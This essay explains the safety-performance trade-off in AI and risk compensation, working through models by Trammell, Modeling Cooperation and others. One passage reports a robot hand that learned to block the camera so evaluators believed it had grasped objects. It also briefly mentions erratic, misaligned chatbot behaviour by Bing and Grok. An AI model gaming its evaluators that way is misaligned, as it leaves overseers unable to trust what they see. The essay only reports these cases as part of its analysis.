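# The trade-off between safety and performance in AI, and whether improving it reduces risk

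## The trade-off curve and the ways it can shift

AI developers often have to choose between a system that does more and a system that is less likely to cause harm. A company can open a model to the public or only to vetted customers, and it can let the model act unattended or have a person approve each step. The more valuable option usually carries more risk. Researchers who study this trade-off draw it as a curve showing the highest safety that current methods can achieve at each level of performance. Safety research moves the curve outward, so that a system with a given level of performance becomes safer. Developers then choose a point on the new curve, and they may give up some or all of the added safety for more performance.

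In 2022 Modeling Cooperation, a group that researches competition over advanced AI, described a hypothetical breakthrough that lets developers align many AI systems, though not all, with a fairly small loss of performance. (To align a system is to make it act according to human values.) The researchers who make the breakthrough tell every relevant company and government about it, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. The group's explanation is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. In the story, competing developers use the whole improvement to increase performance. The old systems would now be safer, but nobody deploys them any more. Modeling Cooperation says that this can happen, but that it does not always happen.

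The puzzle came with a web app for exploring the SPT (safety-performance tradeoff) model, by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation announced the app in August 2022, and GovAI, an AI governance research institute, lists it under December as Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. The working paper behind it, "Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research", dates from August 2022, and an earlier paper by the same group without Bova, "Strategic Implications of AI Safety Research", from February 2021. Neither paper appears to be public, but the abstract of a companion paper is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that race to deploy a risky technology. It concludes that risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making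 the riskiest technologies safer when the competitors are not yet deploying them.

### Performance, safety and the curve

Performance, written C, is how capable a deployed AI system is and how widely its developer deploys it, measured by its value to the developer if nothing goes wrong. This definition follows *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024), which considers a single developer. A model that gains ten points on a benchmark does not gain performance if the improvement has no value to the developer. Opening an unchanged model to ten times as many customers can raise its performance a great deal.

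Safety, written P, is the probability that the deployed system does not cause a specified harm. Trammell has existential catastrophe in mind, but for a car the harm would be a fatal crash. The same system can be very safe with regard to one harm and unsafe with regard to another, so each harm has its own curve. Models of AI policy outside this group also describe an AI technology by its safety and performance, as in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025).

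The trade-off curve typically begins with a flat stretch, because some useful systems pose no threat of the harm. After that, safety falls as performance rises. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the example of a self-driving mode that a carmaker can enable only on highways or also on city streets. The city version is worth more to the owner but encounters many more situations in which it could hurt someone. A carmaker that neglects a known precaution is below the curve and could become safer without giving up performance. Once on the curve, it can become safer only by giving up performance, unless somebody finds better methods. Modeling Cooperation compares this position to that of an investor, who has to accept more risk for a higher expected return.

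The performance limit is the level beyond which a developer would not or could not go even if safety were no concern. Modeling Cooperation calls it the performance boundary and places it where further performance becomes prohibitively costly. Trammell explains that more performance brings in more revenue but also costs more to produce, so at any given time the developer's net value peaks at some finite level. In his aviation example, an airline that ignored the risk of crashes would save its passengers only a few minutes and a little money.

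A developer's restraint is how far it keeps deployed performance below its performance limit out of concern for safety. A developer with no restraint can't respond to safer methods by increasing performance unless its limit rises. Modeling Cooperation concedes that its model leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement encourages researchers to invent technologies that raise the limit.

### The slope as a safety tax

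The slope of the curve shows how much performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. For example, lowering performance from 4 to 3 might raise safety from 80% to 90%. This lost performance is one form of the safety tax, which is whatever performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safe.

An older name for this trade-off is the alignment tax. The term goes back at least to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. He posted the talk that October as *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019). Rohin Shah, who summarised it for a newsletter, defined the term as the extra technical cost for safety. He also noted that Christiano's diagram puts work on society's ability to pay such taxes under strategy and policy. Getting developers to accept more of the tax moves them along the curve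 toward safety, while lowering the tax changes the curve.

Jensen and colleagues define the safety tax as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one, and give it a mathematical form. In their model a developer divides its computing power between safety and performance, and its safety is

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

where s is the odds of avoiding a disaster (odds of 99 to 1 mean 99% safety), X is the computing power spent on safety, p is performance, and A and α describe how productive that spending is. The exponent θ sets the size of the tax. Take a system at odds of 99 to 1 and double its performance without spending more on safety. With θ = 1 the odds halve and the risk of disaster goes from 1% to about 2%. With θ = 2 the odds fall to a quarter and the risk reaches almost 4%. To get back to 99 to 1 in the milder case, with α at 0.5 as in one of the paper's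 illustrations, the developer has to quadruple its spending on safety. Jensen and colleagues support the formula with measurements of how performance grows with computing power, and they acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety does, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate anything about a real model.

A single θ also makes the tax change smoothly with performance, which may not hold for real technologies. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, instead measures the tax as the ratio of investment in safety to investment in capability, and lets it vary with how capable the technology is. Some safety problems have lasting solutions. For example, builders who adopt fire-resistant materials can keep using them in much larger buildings than they first planned. Other problems recur as the technology advances. Each change in computing infrastructure gives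 attackers new openings, so defenders have to keep investing in security. Most technologies have both kinds of problem, and Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak at intermediate levels of capability, while people are still researching how to make the technology safe, and later to settle at a steady rate. For AI, he guesses that the peak comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, a developer that spends a constant share on safety would see its safety fall most sharply over one range of performance, and its experience with weaker systems would be a poor guide to how steep that fall would be.

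The safety tax can also vary across a system's actions. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* considers a developer that spends 100 times the usual amount on the 0.1% of actions that could end in catastrophe and the usual amount on the rest, which raises its total spending by about 10%. This approach requires someone to identify the dangerous actions in advance, and the essay can only suggest ways to do so, such as routing critical work through a few restricted systems, much as companies restrict access to their bank accounts.

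Some markets may have no safety tax. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be zero or negative, which covers the case where only safe systems sell. Few people will buy a self-driving car that they expect to crash, so a carmaker seeking profit also has to pursue safety. But once the car is safe enough to sell, the carmaker still has to decide whether to enable self-driving in cities, and Jensen and colleagues expect a safety tax on that decision. Buyers also care most about harms to themselves. If a chatbot gives a stranger useful advice on building a weapon, it remains just as useful to its other customers, so its developer loses few sales.

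### Outward shifts

An outward shift is any change in methods that raises the attainable safety at some or all levels of performance. Two shifts can raise safety by the same amount at one level of performance but by very different amounts at others. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Before any shift, safety is 100% up to performance 2 and then falls by ten percentage points per unit of performance. Each of the first four shifts raises safety at performance 4 from 80% to 90%.

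| Performance | Before | Proportional gain | Delay | Softening | Gain at low performance only | Gain at high performance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 97.5% | 100% | 95% | 98% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 70% | 82.5% | 80% | 85% | 70% | 78% |
| 6 | 60% | 75% | 70% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Points of safety lost between 4 and 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 2 |

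A proportional gain multiplies the performance available at every level of safety by the same factor. Here the factor is four thirds, so the developer can now have 90% safety at performance 4 instead of 3. Trammell compares this kind of shift to a fall in the price of performance, since the developer gets more performance for the same sacrifice of safety.

A delay lets performance rise further before safety starts to fall. In the table, the decline begins at 3 instead of 2 and is as steep as before. A softening keeps the same starting point but makes safety fall more slowly, here by five points per unit instead of ten. The proportional gain does some of both, moving the start of the decline to about 2.7 and lowering the loss to 7.5 points per unit. Trammell measures performance from the end of the flat stretch, so on his scale a proportional gain is purely a softening.

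Some methods improve safety at only some levels of performance. Better lane-keeping might make a highway-only driving mode safer but do little for a car in city traffic. Better pedestrian recognition could leave the highway mode about as safe as before while bringing a previously withheld city mode close to release.

The bottom row matters most to a developer deciding whether to go further. At performance 4, a delay and a softening provide the same extra safety, but one more unit of performance lowers safety by ten points after the delay and five after the softening. After the gain at low performance, that unit lowers safety by twenty points, which is a strong reason not to go further. After the gain at high performance, it lowers safety by only two, although the system already deployed is no safer than before. Trammell therefore advises safety researchers, other things equal, to look for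 work that protects the medium-performance system a developer was going to release anyway and does little for the more dangerous one it was holding back. But he notes that if many people are already making medium-performance systems safer, extra work there may only replace what others would have done.

Research can favour low performance only to a limited extent. Every curve starts at 100% safety, which can't be improved, so the vertical gap between the old curve and the new one must start at zero and grow as performance rises. The gap may close again at higher performance, as it does in the table.

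### Risk at a fixed level, at the chosen level, and in total

A claim that a new method reduces risk may be about any of three quantities, and a method can lower one while raising another.

The old and new curves can be compared by their risk at a fixed level of performance. For a developer at performance 4, the softening in the table cuts this risk from 20% to 10%. Engineers measure something close to it when they run the same model with and without a safeguard. By definition, every outward shift lowers this risk at some level of performance.

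To measure the change in risk at the level the developer then chooses, we compare the system it used to deploy with the one it deploys afterwards. If the developer moves from 4 to 5 after the softening, its risk is 15% and half of the gain remains. If it moves to 6, its risk is 20% again, as in Modeling Cooperation's puzzle. Testing the safeguard can't measure this change, because it depends on what the developer would have released without the safeguard. Trammell's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes a given model more reliable, but he suggests that it may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

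Total risk includes the risk from every deployed system. Suppose the softening also attracts a second developer, which had stayed out of the market while the risk was 20%, and both now operate at performance 5. Each system has a 15% chance of causing the disaster, so each is safer than the single system was before. If the two risks are independent, the probability that neither system causes the disaster is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, so total risk has risen from 20% to about 28%.

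The result depends on how the risks combine, and Jensen and colleagues consider two rules. Under the first, every developer can cause the disaster, so the safety levels multiply as they do above. Under the second, only the winner of the race can cause it, so overall safety is the average of the developers' safety levels, weighted by each one's chance of winning. If two developers each have a safety level of 85%, the total risk is then 15%, and the same softening has made the world safer. The multiplying rule looks closer to a market where several companies sell powerful models at once, while the winner's rule suits a race toward one decisive system.

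Wider use of a technology can also raise the total risk even as each use becomes safer. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Later safety work made each flight far less dangerous. But if the risk per flight halves while the number of flights triples, for example, the expected number of crashes rises by half.

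## How one developer responds to safer technology

How much of a safety improvement remains after a developer responds to it depends partly on what the developer wants from the technology. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Philip Trammell works this out for a single developer, to show what drives risk compensation even without competitors. People outside the company do an amount S of safety work, and the developer, which does none itself, then decides how much performance to deploy.

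### The developer's choice

A deployed system in the model either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. Trammell sets the developer's value from the catastrophe at zero, so the developer maximises

P × (C + k)

where P is safety and C is performance. The constant k is how much better the developer considers life without the AI than the catastrophe. With k = 1, a developer that deploys nothing still has something worth as much to it as one unit of performance, and it would lose that in a catastrophe.

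For the trade-off curve, Trammell uses

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. Safety is 100% at zero performance and falls as performance rises, and more safety work makes it fall more slowly. To find the best choice of C, we take the derivative of the developer's expected value with respect to C:

exp(−C/S) × (1 − (C + k)/S)

This is positive as long as C + k is less than S and negative once it is greater. The developer therefore raises performance until the two are equal:

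C = S − k

If S is no greater than k, the developer deploys nothing and safety is 100%. For larger S, putting S − k into the formula for safety gives

P = exp(−1 + k/S)

| Safety work, S | Performance chosen, k = 1 | Safety, k = 1 | Safety, k = 0 | Safety, k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 37% | 29% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 37% | 33% |

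With k = 1, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. If the developer kept performance at 1, safety would rise from 61% at S = 2 to 90% at S = 10. Instead, it raises performance to 9 and safety falls to 41%. By its own standards the developer still gains, with its expected value rising from 1.2 to 4.1 over the same range, because the extra performance is worth more to it than the safety it gives up.

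When S increases, the sign of k determines whether safety rises or falls, because the developer weighs proportional gains against proportional losses. A small increase in performance raises C + k at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. Doubling S halves the proportional loss, so the developer increases performance until C + k has also doubled. If k is zero, C itself doubles, so C/S and safety stay the same. If k is 1 and S goes from 2 to 4, C + 1 also goes from 2 to 4, so C triples from 1 to 3. Safety falls because performance has grown faster than safety work. If k is −1, the same change in S raises C only from 3 to 5, and safety rises.

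Trammell considers a positive k typical for an existential catastrophe, since most people would rather live without advanced AI than die from it. He suggests that k may be higher in a richer country, where people have more to lose. But the formula also applies to lesser harms, for which a negative k is easier to imagine. A start-up may consider not deploying worse than an accident if it will go bankrupt without a product and would suffer little if the product hurt strangers.

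A developer with a higher k is still more careful at any given level of safety work. At S = 4, safety is 78% with k = 3 and 29% with k = −1. More safety work makes the careful developer less safe, because that developer had been holding back a lot of performance and safer methods weaken the reason to do so. The reckless developer becomes safer as S rises but remains more dangerous than the careful one.

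### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell explains the result by comparing the developer to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. Suppose a government wants people to eat more carrots, so it funds a growing method that yields 1.2 carrots from land that used to yield one. Carrots become cheaper, and the shopper probably buys more of them. She may buy fewer potatoes if she likes either vegetable equally well, or more if she likes them together in a stew and spends some of her savings on potatoes.

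The developer chooses between combinations of performance and survival. When the level of safety technology, S, is 2, a developer that accepts a 61% chance of survival can have a performance of 1. With the same chance of survival, it can have a performance of 2 when S is 4, and 5 when S is 10. Safety work therefore lets the developer get more performance at the same level of risk. In Trammell's view, a government that funds this work to increase survival is like one that funds carrot farming to get people to eat more potatoes.

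Whether the developer then accepts a lower chance of survival depends on k. With k = 0, the developer's value is P × C, so it values survival only because survival lets it enjoy the performance. Economists call such preferences Cobb-Douglas. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper with these preferences buys proportionally more carrots and the same number of potatoes. Likewise, the developer keeps its safety at 37%.

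When k is positive, the developer's value is P × C + k × P. The added term makes survival valuable even without any performance, so survival and performance become closer substitutes. When performance requires giving up a lot of safety, the developer chooses mostly survival. As the technology gets safer, the developer shifts toward performance. The fixed amount k also becomes small relative to the performance the developer can achieve, so the developer behaves increasingly as if k were zero, and its safety falls toward 37%.

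### The performance limit

So far, the developer could always gain from more performance. Real technologies have a performance limit, which Trammell models by capping C. With k = 1 and a cap of 3, the cap makes no difference until S = 4, where the developer reaches it and safety is 47%. After that, further safety work can't be used to increase performance, so safety rises to 74% at S = 10 and 90% at S = 30.

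Safety therefore follows a U-shape as safety work accumulates. It is 100% while the technology is too dangerous to deploy, falls while the developer is expanding, and recovers once the developer has reached its limit. Safety is 61% at S = 2 and doesn't return to that level until S = 6. No finite amount of work brings it back to 100%. Trammell expects this U-shape to be typical when k is positive and performance has a limit.

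He doubts that a real developer would stop responding to safer methods as abruptly as the modelled one does at the cap. Near the cap, even a small gain in value takes a large increase in technical capability, and probably in risk. The developer will therefore stay slightly below the cap, and safer methods will always lead it to go a little further. He writes that making planes 1% safer would probably make pilots slightly more careless, but by less than 1%.

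How strongly a developer or user compensates for added safety should therefore depend on how much the danger was holding them back. Trammell illustrates this with heroin, which far fewer people use than alcohol, presumably because it is so dangerous. Heroin now causes fewer deaths than alcohol, but if someone made it exactly as safe as alcohol, he thinks it would eventually become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people than alcohol does. He expects the same logic to explain why risk compensation appears stronger in car racing than in ordinary driving.

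Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, arrives at similar mathematics from a different question. He asks how long a society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a constant probability per year, called the hazard, of ending humanity. In one version, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, without limit. This version is Trammell's uncapped model with S equal to the growth rate divided by the hazard. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, which makes k equal to 6.

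At a hazard of 2% a year, S is 5, which is less than k, so the society does best not to use the AI. At 1%, S is 10, and the society does best to use the AI for 40 years. Halving the hazard therefore raises the total risk of extinction from zero to 33%. Jones does not present this as a failure, since consumption grows 55-fold if humanity survives. He says he made up both hazards for illustration.

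The result changes when the wellbeing that consumption can provide has an upper bound. In one such version, lowering the hazard from 2% to 1% a year raises the total risk from zero to only 4%, because the society stops after four and a half years. The same formula gives a total risk of about 5% at a hazard of 0.5% a year and less than 3% at 0.1%. Safety therefore still follows a U-shape when a gradual limit replaces the abrupt cap, but the dip is much shallower.

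### When the developer gains and society loses

A lower probability of survival need not make a decision-maker worse off, as the developer with k = 1 shows. But society may have more to lose than the developer. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but not safe enough for society to benefit. This happens because other people bear part of the harm from a catastrophe.

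An extension of Trammell's capped example shows how wide such a valley might be. Suppose that society values performance as much as the developer does but has a k of 5 instead of 1. Without the AI, society's value is 5. At S = 2, the developer deploys an AI with performance 1, and society's expected value falls to 3.6. It is 3.8 at S = 4 and returns to 5 at about S = 6.4. At S = 10 it is 5.9, so society gains from the deployment despite a 26% chance of catastrophe that it would not face without the AI.

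Safety research that stops partway across the valley leaves society worse off than no research would have. Guest and colleagues recommend rules, rather than less research, to bring the developer's choice closer to society's interests. One option is a licensing system that lets a regulator block deployments. In the example, a regulator that used society's k would block deployment until S passed 5.

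### Other trade-off curves

The exponential curve is a convenient assumption, but a real technology need not follow it. Trammell shows that whenever safety work produces a proportional gain, developers give up less safety for each extra unit of performance. A proportional gain multiplies the performance available at each level of safety by the same factor. A delay does not reduce this trade-off, because it adds a fixed amount of performance at each level of safety.

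The exponential curve also falls from the very beginning, without a flat stretch. When a reader of the essay objected to this, Trammell replied with a curve that starts out flat and then bends downward:

P = 1 − C²/S

With k = 0, the developer's best choice is C = √(S/3), which gives a safety of two thirds whatever the value of S. Quadrupling safety work doubles performance and leaves the risk at one in three. As with the exponential curve, the increase in performance exactly offsets the safety benefit of the extra work, though the level of safety is higher here.

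The size of the effect depends heavily on the curve's shape. If the same curve has k = 1, the developer chooses performance 1 at S = 5, 2 at S = 16 and 3 at S = 33, and its safety is 80%, 75% and 73% respectively. Safety work still makes the developer less safe, but the decline is much smaller than in the exponential case, where safety drops from 100% to 47% as performance goes from zero to 3.

Trammell also says that his results hold for the curve P = S/(C + S), which overstates the case. Safety work does stretch this curve sideways. But safety falls so slowly at high performance that once S exceeds k, more performance is always worth the added risk, and the developer chooses as much as it can. With k = 1 and a performance cap of 3, it deploys nothing up to S = 1 and then goes directly to the cap, so safety drops from 100% to 25%. Further safety work then raises safety steadily, to 57% at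 S = 4 and 77% at S = 10. The U-shape remains, but the whole decline happens at once, when the developer decides to deploy, rather than gradually as safety work increases.

### When the developer misjudges the risk

The developer in the basic model knows exactly how dangerous its system is. Suppose instead that it always believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have. It then chooses C = 2S − k, and with k = 1 its safety is 22% at S = 2 and 15% at S = 10, compared with 61% and 41% for a developer with accurate beliefs. This developer is much more dangerous, but it responds to additional safety work in the same direction. Another reader objected that developers and safety researchers may want much the same things and disagree mainly about the size of the risk. Trammell answered that if their risk estimates differ by a fixed proportion, this changes who chooses to work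 on safety but not how risk compensation works.

A wrong belief about how much the latest work has achieved does change the result. Take k = 0, where a developer with accurate beliefs stays at 37% safety, and suppose that S rises from 1 to 4. A developer that thinks S has risen to 16 increases its performance from 1 to 16, and its safety falls to 2%. One that thinks S has risen only to 2 increases its performance to 2, and its safety rises to 61%. In this model, safety work can therefore do a lot of harm when developers overrate it, and is better than it looks when they underrate it. Trammell advises researchers to prefer work that people underrate, other things equal. He admits that they can follow this advice only so far, because a developer has to know about a method to use it.

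Guest and colleagues describe several ways in which safety work could be overrated. A method may appear to work when it doesn't. In one experiment, a robot hand trained to grasp objects learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A method may also work on current systems but fail on more capable ones. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft could have used existing training methods to make its Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023, less obviously misaligned. They think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the failure did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. Developers may also publicise work that mainly improves their reputation, which critics call safety-washing.

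Correcting an overoptimistic developer's view of the risks gives it a reason to choose less performance, though it does not make any system safer at a given level of performance. Trammell mentions model evaluations, which test a system for dangerous abilities or behaviour, as one way to correct such a developer. A commenter argued that much technical safety research has a similar effect because it helps developers agree on how large the risks are. A shared estimate makes it less likely that one developer with an unusually low estimate presses ahead. Such research could lower risk even where ordinary safety improvements would raise it.

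### Lags and crowding out

In the model, safety work comes first and the developer chooses its performance afterwards, which leaves the most room for risk compensation. If the developer chose first and outsiders then made the system safer, the whole improvement would remain. Trammell thinks reality is a mixture of the two, in which everyone responds to everyone else after some delay. With k = 1, if S rises from 2 to 4 while the developer is still at performance 1, safety rises from 61% to 78%. It stays there until the developer moves to performance 3, when it falls to 47%. A slower response gives people more time with the safer system, so Trammell recommends safety work in fields where developers respond slowly.

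A lag also makes the effect hard to measure. A researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a safety paper has learned little about what companies will do with it later. Trammell notes that drivers may need years to realise their cars have become safer, for instance by seeing fewer of their friends injured, and governments may take even longer to adjust speed limits. A study that ends before these responses will overstate how long the improvement lasts.

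Developers can also respond by doing less safety work themselves. Economists call this crowding out, and Trammell distinguishes it from risk compensation, in which the developer raises performance. His main model excludes crowding out by assuming the developer does no safety work. But crowding out can cancel an improvement even at the performance limit, where risk compensation has stopped. For example, if the developer with k = 1 and a cap of 3 can add safety work at a constant cost of about 0.09 units of value per unit of S, it will want a total of S = 10. If outsiders supply 4 units, it adds 6, and if they supply 8, it adds only 2. Safety is 74% in both cases, so the additional outside work only saves the developer money.

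This example assumes that the developer can replace its own work with outside work one for one, which is more plausible for some research than for others. Guest and colleagues point out that alignment work often makes a product more useful as well as less dangerous, and that companies already have a strong incentive to do the work that makes it more useful. Public money spent on that work may pay for research that companies would have done anyway. Guest and colleagues therefore advise governments and foundations to support work that reduces large risks a lot relative to how much it improves the product.

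### How much compensation to expect

Trammell argues that compensation should typically be more than complete if the developer prefers life without the technology to the catastrophe, and if concern about safety is keeping the technology's performance far below the limit. He rejects the common view that rational people will at worst give up part of a safety improvement. But he thinks compensation is probably only partial in most cases, because safety efforts whose effects have been measured usually do seem to make things somewhat safer. He attributes this to people responding with a lag and to one or both conditions failing, most often the second.

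He draws no conclusion about AI from the model. After a reader worried that people would take risk compensation to be an obvious problem for AI safety, he added a note to the introduction saying he doesn't know whether the effect there is large or small. In May 2024, he guessed that the effect was probably weak because safety concerns were not yet making developers keep performance far below what they could achieve. He expected it to become stronger if developers had systems with enormous potential benefits and large risks, because they would then have much more performance to hold back.

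## Why delaying the trade-off differs from softening it

In Trammell's exponential model, safety work always softens the curve, which is why the developer responds to it so strongly. Research can also change the curve in ways that give the developer little or no reason to raise performance. In every case the total effect is

change in safety = direct gain − loss from higher performance

The direct gain is how much safer the system becomes at the performance level the developer had already chosen. The loss is the safety the developer then gives up by moving to higher performance on the new curve. Modeling Cooperation draws the direct gain as an arrow pointing up to the new curve and the loss as an arrow running down along it.

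For example, a developer with S = 4 and k = 1 deploys a system with performance 3 and 47% safety. If safety work doubles S to 8, the same system becomes 69% safe, a direct gain of a little over 21 points. But the developer now prefers performance 7, and moving there lowers safety by 27 points to 42%, which is less than it started with.

Whether the developer moves to higher performance depends on how much the method improves safety there compared with at its current level. The developer ranks its options by P × (C + k), so multiplying safety by the same factor at every level leaves the ranking unchanged. The softening multiplies safety by about 1.5 at performance 3 and by 2.4 at performance 7, which makes the step from 3 to 7 more attractive. A method with a larger factor at 3 than at 7 would make that step less attractive.

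It would be a coincidence for the loss to cancel the direct gain exactly, as it does in the exponential model when k is zero. People's behaviour would then return the risk to its original level, which some researchers call risk homeostasis. *Considerations on speed selection and risk homeostasis in driving*, an article in a traffic safety journal, models drivers who choose their speed to suit their preferences. It concludes that homeostasis requires very restrictive conditions, but that under more general conditions drivers' behaviour removes a considerable part of the safety gain that engineers expected.

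### Adding a safe stretch to the model

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell does not calculate what happens when research lengthens the flat, safe stretch at the start of the curve. The following calculation extends his model to that case. Let safety be 100% up to a performance of c0 and fall exponentially after that:

P = 1 if C ≤ c0

P = exp(−(C − c0)/S) if C > c0

Within the safe stretch, more performance costs no safety, so the developer always goes at least as far as c0. Beyond it, the derivative of the developer's expected value with respect to C is

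exp(−(C − c0)/S) × (1 − (C + k)/S)

The second factor is the same as in the original model and does not contain c0, so the developer still chooses C = S − k, as long as that exceeds c0. With S = 4 and k = 1, the developer stays at performance 3 whether the safe stretch ends at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and keeps the whole direct gain.

The table compares these delays with the softening and with two methods that improve safety over only part of the range.

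| Shift | Safety at performance 3 | Safety at performance 7 | Performance chosen | Safety at that performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 17% | 3 | 47% |
| Softening, S = 8 | 69% | 42% | 7 | 42% |
| Delay, c0 = 1 | 61% | 22% | 3 | 61% |
| Delay, c0 = 2 | 78% | 29% | 3 | 78% |
| Delay, c0 = 3 | 100% | 37% | 3 | 100% |
| Gain up to performance 3 only | 80% | 17% | 3 | 80% |
| Gain above performance 3 only | 47% | 45% | 7 | 45% |

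A delay of one unit multiplies safety by about 1.28 at both performance 3 and performance 7. Because both systems become safer by the same factor, the developer has no new reason to prefer the higher-performance one. If the delay is longer than three units, the developer raises performance, but only to the point where risk begins. For example, with c0 = 5, it deploys a system with performance 5 at no risk.

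A delay also gives the developer more to lose. Once the developer can have performance 2 in complete safety, going further risks that performance as well as everything it had without the AI. On Trammell's scale, which starts where the safe stretch ends, a delay of two units is the same as raising k from 1 to 3 and gives the same 78% safety.

Real research will often lengthen the safe stretch and soften the decline at once. For such a mixture, the developer's safety is

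P = exp(−1 + (k + c0)/S)

as long as it goes beyond the safe stretch. Safety rises only if k + c0 grows by a larger proportion than S. If S doubles from 4 to 8 and the safe stretch grows from zero to one, k + c0 also doubles, and the developer goes to performance 7 with the same 47% safety as before. If the safe stretch grows to three instead, safety rises to 61%. So when a project makes dangerous systems somewhat safer and a few more systems entirely safe, its effect depends on the proportions.

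### Gains at one end of the curve

Suppose a method raises safety at performance 3 from 47% to 80%, protects smaller systems similarly, and does nothing for larger ones. The developer stays at performance 3 and keeps the whole gain in safety. It had already decided against a larger system when its current one was much less safe, and it would now lose more safety by switching.

Such a gain can lead the developer to reduce performance. If a method made a system with performance 1 completely safe and changed nothing else, the developer would value that system at 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The system at performance 3 is worth only 0.47 × (3 + 1), or about 1.9, so the developer would switch to the safe one. A developer with k = 0 would stay at its starting performance of 4, where its expected value is about 1.5, because the completely safe system would be worth only 1 to it.

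A method that makes only systems above performance 3 safer has no direct benefit, because the deployed system is as dangerous as before. In the table, the method raises safety at performance 7 from 17% to 45%, and the developer moves there because doing so raises its expected value from 1.9 to 3.6. (This assumes that safety falls steeply beyond performance 7, so the developer stops there.) The move lowers the developer's safety by about two percentage points.

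A smaller improvement to the same system would do more harm. The developer is willing to move to performance 7 once safety there passes about 24%. If research stopped at that point, its safety would fall from 47% to 24%. Modeling Cooperation draws a similar conclusion from its model of competing developers. When developers are holding back a lot of performance for safety, small improvements may encourage recklessness, and only the largest are sure to make the outcome safer.

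But the group considers a net increase in risk very unlikely in practice. In its model, this happens only if the improvement works at all levels of performance and a particular rule determines who wins the competition. The condition for the single developer is weaker, since the improvement only has to reach the system it was holding back, but it still requires a developer that holds a system back because it is dangerous.

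### Where to aim safety work

This comparison leads to Trammell's advice to protect the system a developer was going to deploy anyway. In the self-driving example, that means prioritising better lane-keeping over better pedestrian recognition.

He adds that the best systems to target with this work depend on k, the constant for how much decision-makers value life without the technology. Work that mostly makes larger systems safer should cause less risk compensation where k is low. Where k is high, decision-makers are more willing to give up performance for survival, so work that mostly makes smaller systems safer should do more good. For example, the developer with k = 1 retreats to performance 1, while the one with k = 0 does not.

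Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, makes a similar distinction in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to withhold an AI until the problem is solved. They are likely to overlook or fail to understand an illegible problem, so they may deploy the AI anyway. Solving a legible problem brings deployment forward, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai therefore thinks work on legible problems has low or even negative value, while work on illegible problems does not have this drawback. He argues that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders then have a reason to wait.

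Trammell and Dai both want researchers to avoid removing the obstacle that is holding back a dangerous system. Trammell looks at which system a method protects, while Dai looks at which problem it solves, so they can favor different work. For example, a highly capable future system may have a flaw that its developer would never notice. Dai would work on that flaw, and Trammell's reasoning would not count against doing so, because the flaw was not deterring the developer.

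Several readers doubted that obvious problems delay deployment. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its Grok chatbot. When another reader made a similar objection, Dai replied that his argument would then apply to whichever problems do delay deployment. His argument remains logically consistent, but researchers would still have to find out which problems those are, which is hard.

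The main argument against protecting medium-performance systems is that the most capable systems are the most dangerous and may get too little attention. Trammell acknowledges this, and his point about duplicated effort supports it, since fewer people work on systems that are years away.

The argument is stronger still if the developer might deploy the system at performance 7 however unsafe it is, for instance because a rival forces it to. In that case, raising safety at performance 7 from 17% to 45% prevents a great deal of harm. If the developer would otherwise have stayed at performance 3, moving to 7 lowers safety by only two points. With these numbers, the work reduces the expected risk if the chance that the developer would have gone to performance 7 anyway is above about 7.5%. If the work raises safety at performance 7 only to 24%, that chance must be almost 80%. Safety work on highly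 capable systems therefore looks much better when it's likely to raise their safety a lot.

The ranking of delay and softening can reverse if a developer has no restraint and always deploys as much performance as it can. If its limit is performance 3, a delay of two units gives 78% safety and softening by doubling S gives 69%. The two are equal at performance 4, and at performance 7 softening is ahead by 42% to 29%. One reader of Trammell's essay thought that AI developers were not holding back much and might never do so. If that is right, there is no risk compensation to avoid, and researchers should care only about how safe their methods make the systems that developers will eventually build.

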